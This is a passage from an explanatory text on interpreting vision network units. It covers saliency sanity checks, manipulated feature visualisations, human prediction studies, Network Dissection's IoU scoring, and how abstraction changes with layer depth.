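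The networks included Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient changed as the weights were randomised. The pictures from guided backpropagation did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were randomised. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical procedure that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained network.

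In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the training labels instead of the weights, then trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images. The networks must have memorised the labels, because their accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The pictures from guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit and looked plausible.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the weight test on three networks with a wider set of methods, including the deconvnet, which the earlier test had left out. The deconvnet failed too, because its pictures did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

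Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a good objection to this test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random one often will too. Similar pictures from the two networks could therefore both be correct. Many ImageNet photographs also show one object in the centre.

They therefore built tasks in which a random network should give a different answer from a trained one. In one task, each image consisted of two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs when the network had random weights, but only the espresso after training. By this test the method does depend on the network's weights, and it did as well as the plain gradient.

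The two sets of results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can pick out the relevant object when the image contains a competing one, but its picture of a lone, centred object looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Many of the familiar pictures show a lone, centred object. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test the deconvnet, and they used the pictures to explain class predictions, so it is still unclear how far their defence extends to hidden units.

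### Making a synthetic picture show anything

Activation maximisation avoids this problem. It starts from noise, so there is no photograph to recover, and in its basic form it follows the true gradient. But the finished image may be unlike anything the network normally receives. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this weakness to build networks whose synthetic pictures are misleading.

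Their first method uses a small circuit of extra units. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers train a further unit, E, to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of activation maximisation. This is an easy distinction, since the search begins with noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. With a large constant k, the rest of the circuit amounts to

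B = relu(D − k·E)
C = relu(F − k·(1 − E))
A = relu(B + C)

For a photograph, E is 1 and the large k pushes B to zero, so A equals F, the response to feathers. During activation maximisation, E is 0 and C goes to zero, so A equals D, the response to doughnuts. Unit A therefore responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, but its synthetic picture shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every output unit of GoogLeNet, which let them rearrange all the pictures as they liked or make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E was wrong 0.51% of the time.

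The second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually excite a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay at zero for all natural images and switch on only at these higher activations, where they control the search for the synthetic image. In one layer of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, all 512 units then had nearly the same synthetic picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

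Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, which matters for an outside auditor but hardly for a researcher studying their own network. So Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered GoogLeNet. They took the synthetic picture for an output unit, such as the one for a class of cats, recorded which units it activated in each layer, and compared this pattern with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

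The similarity score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for a real cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion seems a little too strong for the evidence. Photographs of the same class often share backgrounds and lighting as well as an object. A synthetic picture may leave out the background and lighting, which would lower its score even if it showed the object correctly. The check also covers only output units, chosen because everyone knows what they should respond to. Still, the middle layers of GoogLeNet supposedly respond to parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat ought to activate roughly the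 same units there as real cats do.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no version of activation maximisation can offer a general guarantee, however much it is improved. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image into a number, and assume the method works perfectly. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with both values. They then ask whether the viewer can predict f(x) for some other image x.

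Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit f and every rule for turning pictures into predictions, there is a unit f′ with the same two pictures and the same two values for which the rule is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 on some image.

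A function of a single number shows why. Let f rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 without ever falling. It might stay near 0 until just before x = 1, or jump almost to 1 just after x = 0. Both versions have the same minimum at x = 0 and the same maximum at x = 1, but they differ by nearly 1 at x = 0.5.

A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold for neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as constants and straight lines of one variable. A firm limit on how fast f can change may also be enough to answer the second, easier question.

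These worst-case results show that a viewer would misjudge some unit with the same pictures, but not that training tends to produce such units. Experiments are needed to find out how much the pictures help with real units.

### Asking people to predict a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use reference images to predict what activates a GoogLeNet unit. Participants saw some reference images that strongly activated the unit and some that gave its lowest activations. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that strongly activated the unit. The reference images were either synthetic pictures, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, or ImageNet photographs. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

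| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 10 people | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| One strongly activating image only, second experiment, 23 people | 65% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

Synthetic pictures carry information about real units, since people did better with them than with no reference images, when they were close to chance. People did better still with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. When they chose correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than laypeople.

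Half of all blind guesses are right, so the percentages overstate how often people recognised the pattern. If people either recognised it or guessed, 82% correct means they recognised it in 64% of trials, and 92% correct means 84%. For a single synthetic picture, the usual format in publications, the recognition rate is only 30%.

The task probably favours photographs somewhat, because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs for this because practical uses of these methods involve natural inputs. They also checked whether researchers publish unusually clear examples. Units that looked easy to interpret gave slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant. This is somewhat reassuring about the hand-picked pictures in earlier papers, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a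 moderate difference.

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and a larger or better-trained network might have clearer units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine networks of 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units.

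Scale made no practical difference. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and they scored lower on the two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. They did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures in all seven networks where the two were compared. The researchers made no synthetic pictures for the two vision transformers because there was no agreed method for that design. Zimmermann and others had also found in 2021 that synthetic pictures help, but no more than strongly activating photographs do.

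One network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, did benefit in the synthetic condition. Its synthetic pictures were significantly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, though still much less useful than photographs. This fits the idea that part of the trouble with synthetic pictures comes from patterns that excite a network without resembling anything natural.

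Zimmermann and colleagues released their data so that others could build automated measures that need no human participants. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes pipelines in which language models propose and then evaluate explanations of individual units. A pipeline that receives only a unit's strongest images would still lack evidence of how the unit responds to other images, as would a person looking at nine photographs.

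### Evidence without a backward pass

The criticisms of the backward rules do not apply to the photographs. Finding a unit's nine strongest images takes only forward passes, so whatever the deconvnet adds or leaves out does not affect which images are chosen. Occlusion also needs no backward pass, so the drop in a unit's activity when a grey square covered the Pomeranian's face independently confirmed the deconvnet's picture of that unit.

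Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always combining them with photographs. However, they cite Nanfack and others (2024), who show that someone with access to the network can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit most. For a network that nobody has altered, agreement between the strongest photographs, an occlusion test and a synthetic picture is good evidence about what excites a unit most.

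The pictures are much weaker evidence about a unit's responses below its maximum. Two units could respond most strongly to the same nine dog faces, while one responds to nothing else and the other responds at 70% of its maximum to bears, rugs and winter coats. Neither the photographs nor a synthetic picture would distinguish them, and occluding parts of the dog photographs wouldn't either.

The prediction experiments leave the same gap, partly by design. Borowski and colleagues chose test photographs from the two ends of each unit's response range to give participants the best possible chance, so 92% is close to an upper limit. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs that produced less extreme responses, participants scored much lower.

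## How can a unit's meaning be measured?

A unit's name implies which images should excite it and which shouldn't. To count the nameable units in a layer, researchers need to score how well each unit's name fits, using the same procedure for all of them. They can ask people what the images that excite a unit most have in common, then count the exceptions. Or they can use images in which people have already outlined the objects, and compute which outlines best match the unit's activity.

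### Asking people for a name

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured the meaning of units by asking people. They compared two networks with the same architecture, essentially AlexNet's. One learned to classify the objects in ImageNet photographs and labelled 57.4% of test images correctly. The other learned to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as offices, restaurants and streets, and was right 50.0% of the time.

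For each unit, they took the 60 images that excited it most and marked out the region responsible for the response. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then did three things:

1. They wrote down the common theme in their own words, for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
2. They marked the images that didn't fit the theme.
3. They assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

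To catch careless work, each task included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers had to mark these as misfits before submitting. To pass the 75% precision bar, a unit needed a theme that fitted more than 45 of its 60 images.

About 60% of the units in each layer met that threshold, so nameable units were roughly as common in early layers as in late ones. Their themes changed with depth. After the first two pooling steps, they were mostly simple elements and colours, while the fourth convolutional layer and the last pooled layer had many more objects and scenes. Both networks showed this trend, but it was stronger in the scene network.

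The last pooled layer of the scene network has 256 units. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people at different sizes or doing different things, and six to different types of lamp, but 115 did not detect any object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have been incomplete, or that these units represent textures or parts that complement the objects. In the same layer of the object network, 15 units responded to dogs and several more to dogs' legs and bodies.

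"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" also examined which objects the network had units for. Using a separate set of 8,220 scene photographs with every object outlined, the paper counted how often each object appeared and how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with the object's frequency and at 0.84 with its usefulness. This fits the idea that training on scenes favours objects that help identify them, though it is only a correlation within one network.

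The naming task gives broad names an advantage, and the 75% bar doesn't address this. Workers judged each name on the same 60 images they had used to invent it, so if a unit responds only to red cars, "vehicles" fits every image as well as "red cars" does. The study also didn't put an untrained network through the same task. Any filter, trained or not, will select images that have something in common, so it's hard to say how far above the baseline a figure of 60% is.

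### A fixed list of names

People are also slow, and later networks have thousands of units in a single layer. *Network Dissection*, a 2017 paper from the same MIT group, replaced the workers with a fixed list of names and a large set of images marked to show where each named thing appears. The image set is called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled".

Broden merges five existing datasets. Its 1,197 concepts include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.) The average scene has 38 images, the average object 491, and the average colour more than 59,000. The researchers left out any label with fewer than ten images.

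Most labels mark the exact pixels they apply to, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program assigned the colour labels. The researchers merged synonyms and ignored words for position such as "left" and "top". A black pixel on the left front leg of a cat therefore has three labels: "cat", "leg" and "black".

### Scoring a unit against the list

Network Dissection treats each unit as if its task were to mark all the pixels that belong to some concept, and finds the concept that the unit marks most accurately. The procedure requires no training or backpropagation.

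1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each unit has its own threshold, since a value that is high for one unit may be ordinary for another.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the neighbouring values.
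4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. Call the marked region M(x).
5. For each concept c, compare M(x) with L_c(x), the region that carries the label c:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Give the unit the name with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for the concept.

The upper sum counts the pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present. The lower sum counts the pixels where at least one of these is true. IoU (intersection over union) is 1 when the two regions match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. Missing pixels that belong to the concept and activating on pixels outside it both lower the score.

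The sums run over many images at once, but only those with at least one label in the same category as c. Otherwise, a unit that responds to stripes would get a lower score for responding to striped curtains in photographs that nobody had labelled for texture.

To summarise a layer, the researchers count the different names among its detectors and call the total the number of unique detectors. Fifteen building detectors in a layer add only one to this number. The researchers can use the same count to compare single units with random mixtures of units.

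### What an IoU of 0.04 means

The cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because the threshold in step 2 limits how high the score can go. Suppose the labelled images contain a million pixels, the unit is active on 0.5% of them (5,000), and the concept covers 2% (20,000).

If a unit is active on 5,000 pixels and a concept covers 20,000, or about 2% of all pixels, then about 100 of the unit's active pixels will fall on the concept by chance. The union is 24,900 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is about 0.004. If every active pixel falls on the concept, the overlap is 5,000 and the union is 20,000, which gives an IoU of 0.25. This unit can't score higher because the concept covers four times as many pixels as the unit does.

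A unit that just reaches 0.04 overlaps the concept by about 962 pixels, nearly ten times the number expected by chance. About 19% of the unit's active area lies on the concept, and the active area covers about 5% of the concept.

The same calculation for concepts of other sizes gives quite different results:

| Pixels covered by the concept | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Active area on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Part of the concept covered at IoU 0.04 |
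|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels could not pass, because even a perfectly placed unit would score below 0.04. The eleven colours divide all the pixels among them, so the average colour covers about 9% and a common one may exceed the upper limit.

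The reliability a unit needs to pass the cut-off therefore varies with the size of the concept. For a large concept, most of the unit's active area must fall on the concept, while for a small one a twentieth is enough. Whether this is too lenient a test for calling a unit a "detector" depends on how many misses and false alarms one accepts. *Network Dissection* uses the cut-off mainly to compare networks, and reports that other values change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable. The number of detectors in any one layer thus depends partly on a conventional choice of cut-off.

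The *Network Dissection* project page shows selected units for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes from three scene classifiers. Their scores range from 0.058 for one train unit to 0.293 for another. Even the best of these showcase examples scores far below 1.

The choice of 0.5% also affects the names. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, varied this share from 0.25% to 4%. The method found fewer objects with a smaller share and named more units after colours and textures with a larger one. At the usual threshold, one unit matched horses and another matched paintings, but both matched "brown" best at a loose threshold.

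The arithmetic above helps to explain this. Suppose brown covers 10% of all pixels and horses cover 2%. A unit whose active pixels are all brown gets an IoU of 0.05 for "brown". If 24% of those pixels also lie on horses, it gets slightly more than 0.05 for "horse", so it is named "horse". Zhou, Bau and colleagues chose the strict threshold deliberately, because it brings out the more specific concept. But the name then describes only the strongest 0.5% of the unit's responses, so a person who relied on it would not expect the unit's weaker responses to other brown things.

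### Do people accept the automatic names?

The researchers checked the names given to units in the 2014 study's scene-trained network. Three people had described each unit and stated how confident they were. The researchers took the most common description, or the one given with the most confidence if the three disagreed. New raters then judged whether that description was valid, and units whose descriptions passed counted as interpretable.

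For each interpretable unit, raters saw a short phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether the phrase described most of the regions. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
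| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic names accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In the last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human ones. In conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%. *Network Dissection* attributes the low figure for conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the units there well.

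The comparison favours the human descriptions, because a unit entered the test only if earlier raters had accepted its human description. The 91% therefore measures how consistently people agree on a description that has already been accepted once. The automatic names were not filtered this way. However, the test left out 62 of the 256 units in conv5, and 71% of the remaining 194 is about 138 units, a little over half of the layer.

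Acceptance also varied with the type of unit. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic names for object units and 86% for scene units, but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of those texture units, so people could recognise the patterns.

Some disagreements between people and the program are more about description than error. People called one conv4 unit "windows" where the program chose "chequered", and another "horizontal lines" where it chose "crosswalk". The names in each pair fit many of the same image regions, but they imply different responses to a chessboard or a set of blinds.

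### Names that are too broad

Raters who see only a unit's strongest regions cannot choose reliably between a specific name and a broader one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a unit that responds only to pets. Given images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. A rater who sees only those three images will accept "pet", but also "animal". Both names have a precision of 100% as the term is used here, because both fit every image that activates the unit.

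Using only recall (the hit rate) causes the opposite error. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" all get 100%, since the unit is active on every dog, cat and pet. IoU is highest for the right name, "pet", at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

(Oikarinen and colleagues use the words precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

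They turned this example into two tests for any scoring method, each starting with a unit and its correct concept. In the first test, they delete half of the concept's labels at random. In the second, they keep all the true labels and add an equal number of false ones to other images. A useful score should fall in both tests, because the altered concept is too narrow in the first and too broad in the second. They applied the tests to 18 scores, using units from image and language networks.

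IoU fell for 94% of the units when labels were missing and for almost all of them when there were extra labels. It was one of only five scores that passed. Raters in the 2014 study assess the share of a unit's strongest images that fit its name, and raters in the 2017 check assess essentially the same thing. That share almost always fell when labels were missing, but it didn't fall for any unit when there were extra labels.

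A program that always chose a broad enough word could do well with raters, so their approval in 2017 is weaker support for Network Dissection's names than the percentages suggest. The IoU scores behind the names are more reliable than the ratings meant to confirm them, because a broad word usually covers many pixels where the unit is inactive, which lowers its score.

In another experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues, plain correlation between a unit's activity and the presence of a concept outperformed IoU. They used units whose correct names they knew, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct names above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, and the rating of strongest images 0.67. They think IoU probably did worse than correlation because it reduces every response to active or inactive. Correlation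 also uses the weaker responses, which IoU's threshold discards.

### Which names appear in which layer

The longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues sorts the interpretable units of the scene network by type of description.

| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
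| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

The layers differ in size, so shares are more informative than counts. Colour units make up 38% of conv1 and 5% of conv5. Object units rise from 2% of conv1 to 9% of conv2, 28% of conv3, 33% of conv4 and 45% of conv5. Leaving aside conv1, which has only two object units, the largest relative increase is between conv2 and conv3. Texture units are most numerous in conv4, which has 72.

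Those two object units in conv1 are almost certainly misnamed, because the layer's 11-pixel filters are too small to cover an object in an ordinary photograph. The second group of raters accepted only half of the human descriptions for them and none of the automatic names. People sometimes see an object in a set of patches that contains only edges or blobs, so it helps to have a second group check the descriptions.

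The total for conv5 also differs between the two studies. In the 2014 study, 115 of the 256 units detected no object, leaving 141 that did. The later table lists 114 object units in the corresponding layer. The later study kept only descriptions that further raters had validated, which probably explains part of the gap. By either count, about half of the units in this last layer respond to things that people describe as objects, even though the network was never given labels for those objects.

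### Airplanes without an airplane label

In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied an updated version of the method to a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. VGG-16 is deeper than AlexNet. The researchers now counted a unit as active on the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, and they got labels from a segmentation model, a separate network that outlines objects in photographs, instead of from people. With these labels, they could score the units on the kind of scene photographs the network was trained to sort, using validation images left out of its training.

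The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units. At the same cut-off of 0.04, they matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of different concepts, and several units may match the same one. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, the units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Most of the increase was in whole objects, while the number of parts fell slightly.

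These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of 2017. With 1% of pixels active, a concept can cover up to 25% of the image area and still reach 0.04. For a concept that covers 2%, a unit now needs about 12% of its active area on the concept to reach 0.04, down from 19%. The list of names also had many more parts, partly because the researchers split each object into its top, bottom, left and right halves.

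The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its average IoU against human labels was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. Random mistakes would lower an accurate unit's score, but a unit that made the same mistakes as the model would score too high, for example if both confused a certain type of roof with a wing.

The main example is unit 150 in conv5_3, the airplane unit, whose IoU with the airplane regions is 9.0%. The scene labels related to aviation are "airfield", "airport terminal", "hangar", "landing deck" and "runway", and photographs of these scenes don't always contain an airplane.

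The unit's IoU is only 9.0%, although its balanced accuracy at telling airplanes from other objects on ImageNet is 85.6%. Much of the difference could come from the threshold. If airplanes appeared only in those five kinds of scene, in every photograph, and filled a tenth of each, they would cover about 0.14% of all pixels. The threshold makes the unit active on 1% of pixels, roughly seven times as many, so its IoU could not exceed about 14%. On these assumptions, a unit with an IoU of 9.0% covers about two thirds of the airplane area, although only 9% of its active area lies on airplanes. The true share of airplane pixels may be quite different, but the example shows how a unit can score low on a rare object even if it hardly ever misses it.

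The ImageNet test has no such limit, because Bau and colleagues could choose a higher threshold. They counted an image as an airplane if the unit's peak response exceeded 23.4. The network had been trained on different photographs and classes from ImageNet's. People labelled the ImageNet photographs, so the segmentation model's errors don't affect the test. The name "airplane" predicts this unit's responses to new images, but the result covers one unit that the researchers chose to display. Testing whether the classifier relies on that unit requires removing it.

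### A different list, a different name

Network Dissection can only name a unit after a concept in its dataset, Broden. Zhou, Bau and colleagues note that a unit might detect "the corner of a room" and get no credit, because Broden lacks that concept. A unit may also detect something narrower than any listed concept. If it responds only to the legs of wooden stools, it would cover so little of the area labelled "chair" that it might fall below the cut-off. The method may also miss a concept that several units represent jointly, because it scores each unit alone.

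Failures of this kind make the number of detectors too low, and other problems can make a name wrong. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared the names that the method gives units when it uses images from ADE20k and when it uses images from Pascal. Of 123 units that responded strongly with both datasets, 69 received very different names. Only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both names, which suggests that the difference rarely arose because a unit responds to several things and each dataset contained a different one. For most of the others, at least one of the names described the unit poorly on the other set of images.

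Broden merges images from both sources, which should reduce this problem, but it is still only one collection. The name Network Dissection gives a unit is best read as the closest match among Broden's labels on Broden's images. Confirming the name requires a second set of images, as in the airplane test.

Later methods loosen the restriction to a list of single words. Some combine concepts, so that a unit can have a name such as "cat OR dog". Others use models trained on images and text, which can score a name without outlined regions, or language models that describe the images that activate the unit most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues compared many of these methods on two ImageNet classifiers in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They measured the correlation between a unit's activity and the presence of the named thing across the whole ImageNet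 validation set, using the SigLIP model to estimate what each image contained.

For the last block of ResNet-50, Network Dissection reached an average correlation of 0.12. Allowing combinations of Broden's concepts raised it to 0.14. Linear Explanations, the best method that used a single concept, reached 0.24. Oikarinen and colleagues think the methods based on Broden did poorly because it lacks concepts that are important for ImageNet, such as animal species. They expect these methods to do better on lower layers or on networks trained on scenes, as in the original studies. Network Dissection scored only 0.03 on a vision transformer, but each unit there had one value for the whole image, and the method is designed for a map.

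They then asked people to judge the images for the five best methods, covering 100 randomly chosen units from each network. Linear Explanations again scored highest, with an average correlation of about 0.19. Newer methods based on large language models did worse, apparently because they focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly and produce descriptions too narrow to cover its weaker responses. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time in an earlier trial, which would lower the correlations, but the methods ranked similarly when SigLIP replaced the human raters.

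Even the best short names of 2025 predict only a small part of how a typical unit in a late layer responds to ordinary photographs. This may be partly because the methods choose poor names and partly because no short name fits the units. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the field has many practical tools for naming units but lacks a rigorous theory of when those names are reliable.

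## Does depth bring more abstract content?

Later layers have more units that people name after objects and fewer that they name after colours. Whether this means the content becomes more abstract with depth depends on what "abstract" means. The word could refer to at least four properties here, and a network could have any of them without the others. A layer's values might change less when an object moves or grows in the picture. A simple classifier might be able to predict the class label from those values. The units might respond to whole objects instead of the textures that cover them. Or the layer might group related categories, such as all vehicles.

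### Tolerance to shifts, scaling and rotation

Zeiler and Fergus shifted, rescaled and rotated five photographs by varying amounts and measured the distance between a layer's values for the original and altered images. Small changes had a large effect on layer 1. The effect on layer 7 was smaller, and for shifts and scaling it grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The network's output was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

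Some of the contrast between the layers follows from their design. Layer 1 consists of maps, so when the image moves, each response moves to a different place in the list of values. The distance is then large even if the same units still respond to the same edges. Layer 7 has no spatial positions, and pooling in earlier layers has already reduced the effect of some small shifts. Training also contributed to the contrast, since Zeiler and Fergus used several shifted and mirrored crops of every photograph under the same label, though they mention no rotated copies.

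This kind of tolerance seems to depend heavily on the training images. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) rotated the ImageNet validation images by 90 degrees and classified them again with GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, but by only 4% for invertebrates, which appear at many angles in the training photographs. Removing colour reduced accuracy by 60% for fruit but by only 3% for wheeled vehicles, whose colours vary widely in the training set. Depth may make tolerance possible, but the network became tolerant mainly to the kinds of variation found within a class in its training images.

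### Reading the labels from each layer

Researchers can test how well a layer's values predict the labels by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on those values alone. Zeiler and Fergus did this with Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two collections of object photographs smaller than ImageNet. A few of these photographs were also in ImageNet, so they first removed the duplicates from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on each layer's values.

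| Top layer kept | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Zeiler and Fergus report that results improve steadily with depth and are best when all the layers are used. This is true for Caltech-256, while on Caltech-101 layer 5 did slightly better than layer 7, though the difference is within the reported margins.

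Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the same idea to the labels a network was originally trained on. A probe takes the values h of one layer and computes softmax(Wh + b). Training the probe adjusts only W and b, so the network doesn't change. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on ImageNet fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with only one tiny rise in between.

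The probes received more input values in later layers, since the researchers kept one value per unit and the number of units grew from 256 to 2,048. This can't explain the whole trend, because the error still fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 units each.

A later layer can't contain more information about the label than the layer below it, since it has no other source. But a weighted sum can extract that information more easily from the later layer. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't recognise the lion from it quickly enough to escape.

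Training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, so regular improvement from layer to layer was not guaranteed. This improvement doesn't always require training. In a small network for handwritten digits, probes on untrained layers already reduced the error from 8% to 2%. More depth also doesn't help every class. Alsallakh and colleagues found that GoogLeNet did worse than the shallower AlexNet on visually simple classes such as "ping-pong ball", and that classifying those images from GoogLeNet's intermediate layers worked better than using its output.

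### Features for other classes

In ordinary speech, an abstract idea applies to many cases. By that standard, the late layers are less abstract than the early ones. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained new layers above them to classify B.

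A loss of accuracy could mean that the copied layers were too specific to A, or that the original layers had adapted to one another so closely that new upper layers couldn't relearn how to work with the lower ones. As a control, the researchers copied the first n layers of network B and retrained the rest on B itself.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell from layer 3 upwards, but in layers 3 to 5 most of the loss also appeared in the control, so it came from breaking up layers that had learned together. In layers 6 and 7 the control's accuracy had nearly recovered, and most of the remaining loss came from features specific to A's classes.

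When the classes are split at random, both networks are trained on some cats and some dogs, which makes transfer easier. Yosinski and colleagues also separated 551 classes of mostly man-made things from 449 natural ones. The performance loss at the last transferred layer was then 25%, compared with 8% for the random split. Features from the other half were still better than random weights, which gave near-chance accuracy once three or more layers were random. In at least one of those cases, the layers above the random ones had failed to train.

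The probe and transfer results therefore show the same trend with depth. Later layers make the trained classes easier to separate, partly by specialising in them. Neither experiment shows what a unit in a late layer responds to, and a layer of units that detect fur textures well could do well on both tests.

### How much of an object fits

A unit can respond to a whole object only if the object fits inside the region that affects the unit. Zhou and colleagues used their occlusion test, with squares 11 pixels wide, to measure this region in five layers of their object and scene networks.

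| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, object network | Measured, scene network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

The widths are in pixels. Between the second and last pooling steps, the theoretical width nearly triples, while the measured width doesn't quite double. A square 72 pixels wide covers about a tenth of the input image, which is enough for a distant lamp or a dog's face, but not for a dog that fills the photograph. Many "object" units in these layers must therefore respond to small objects or to distinctive parts of large ones. The fully connected layers above can combine parts from anywhere in the image.

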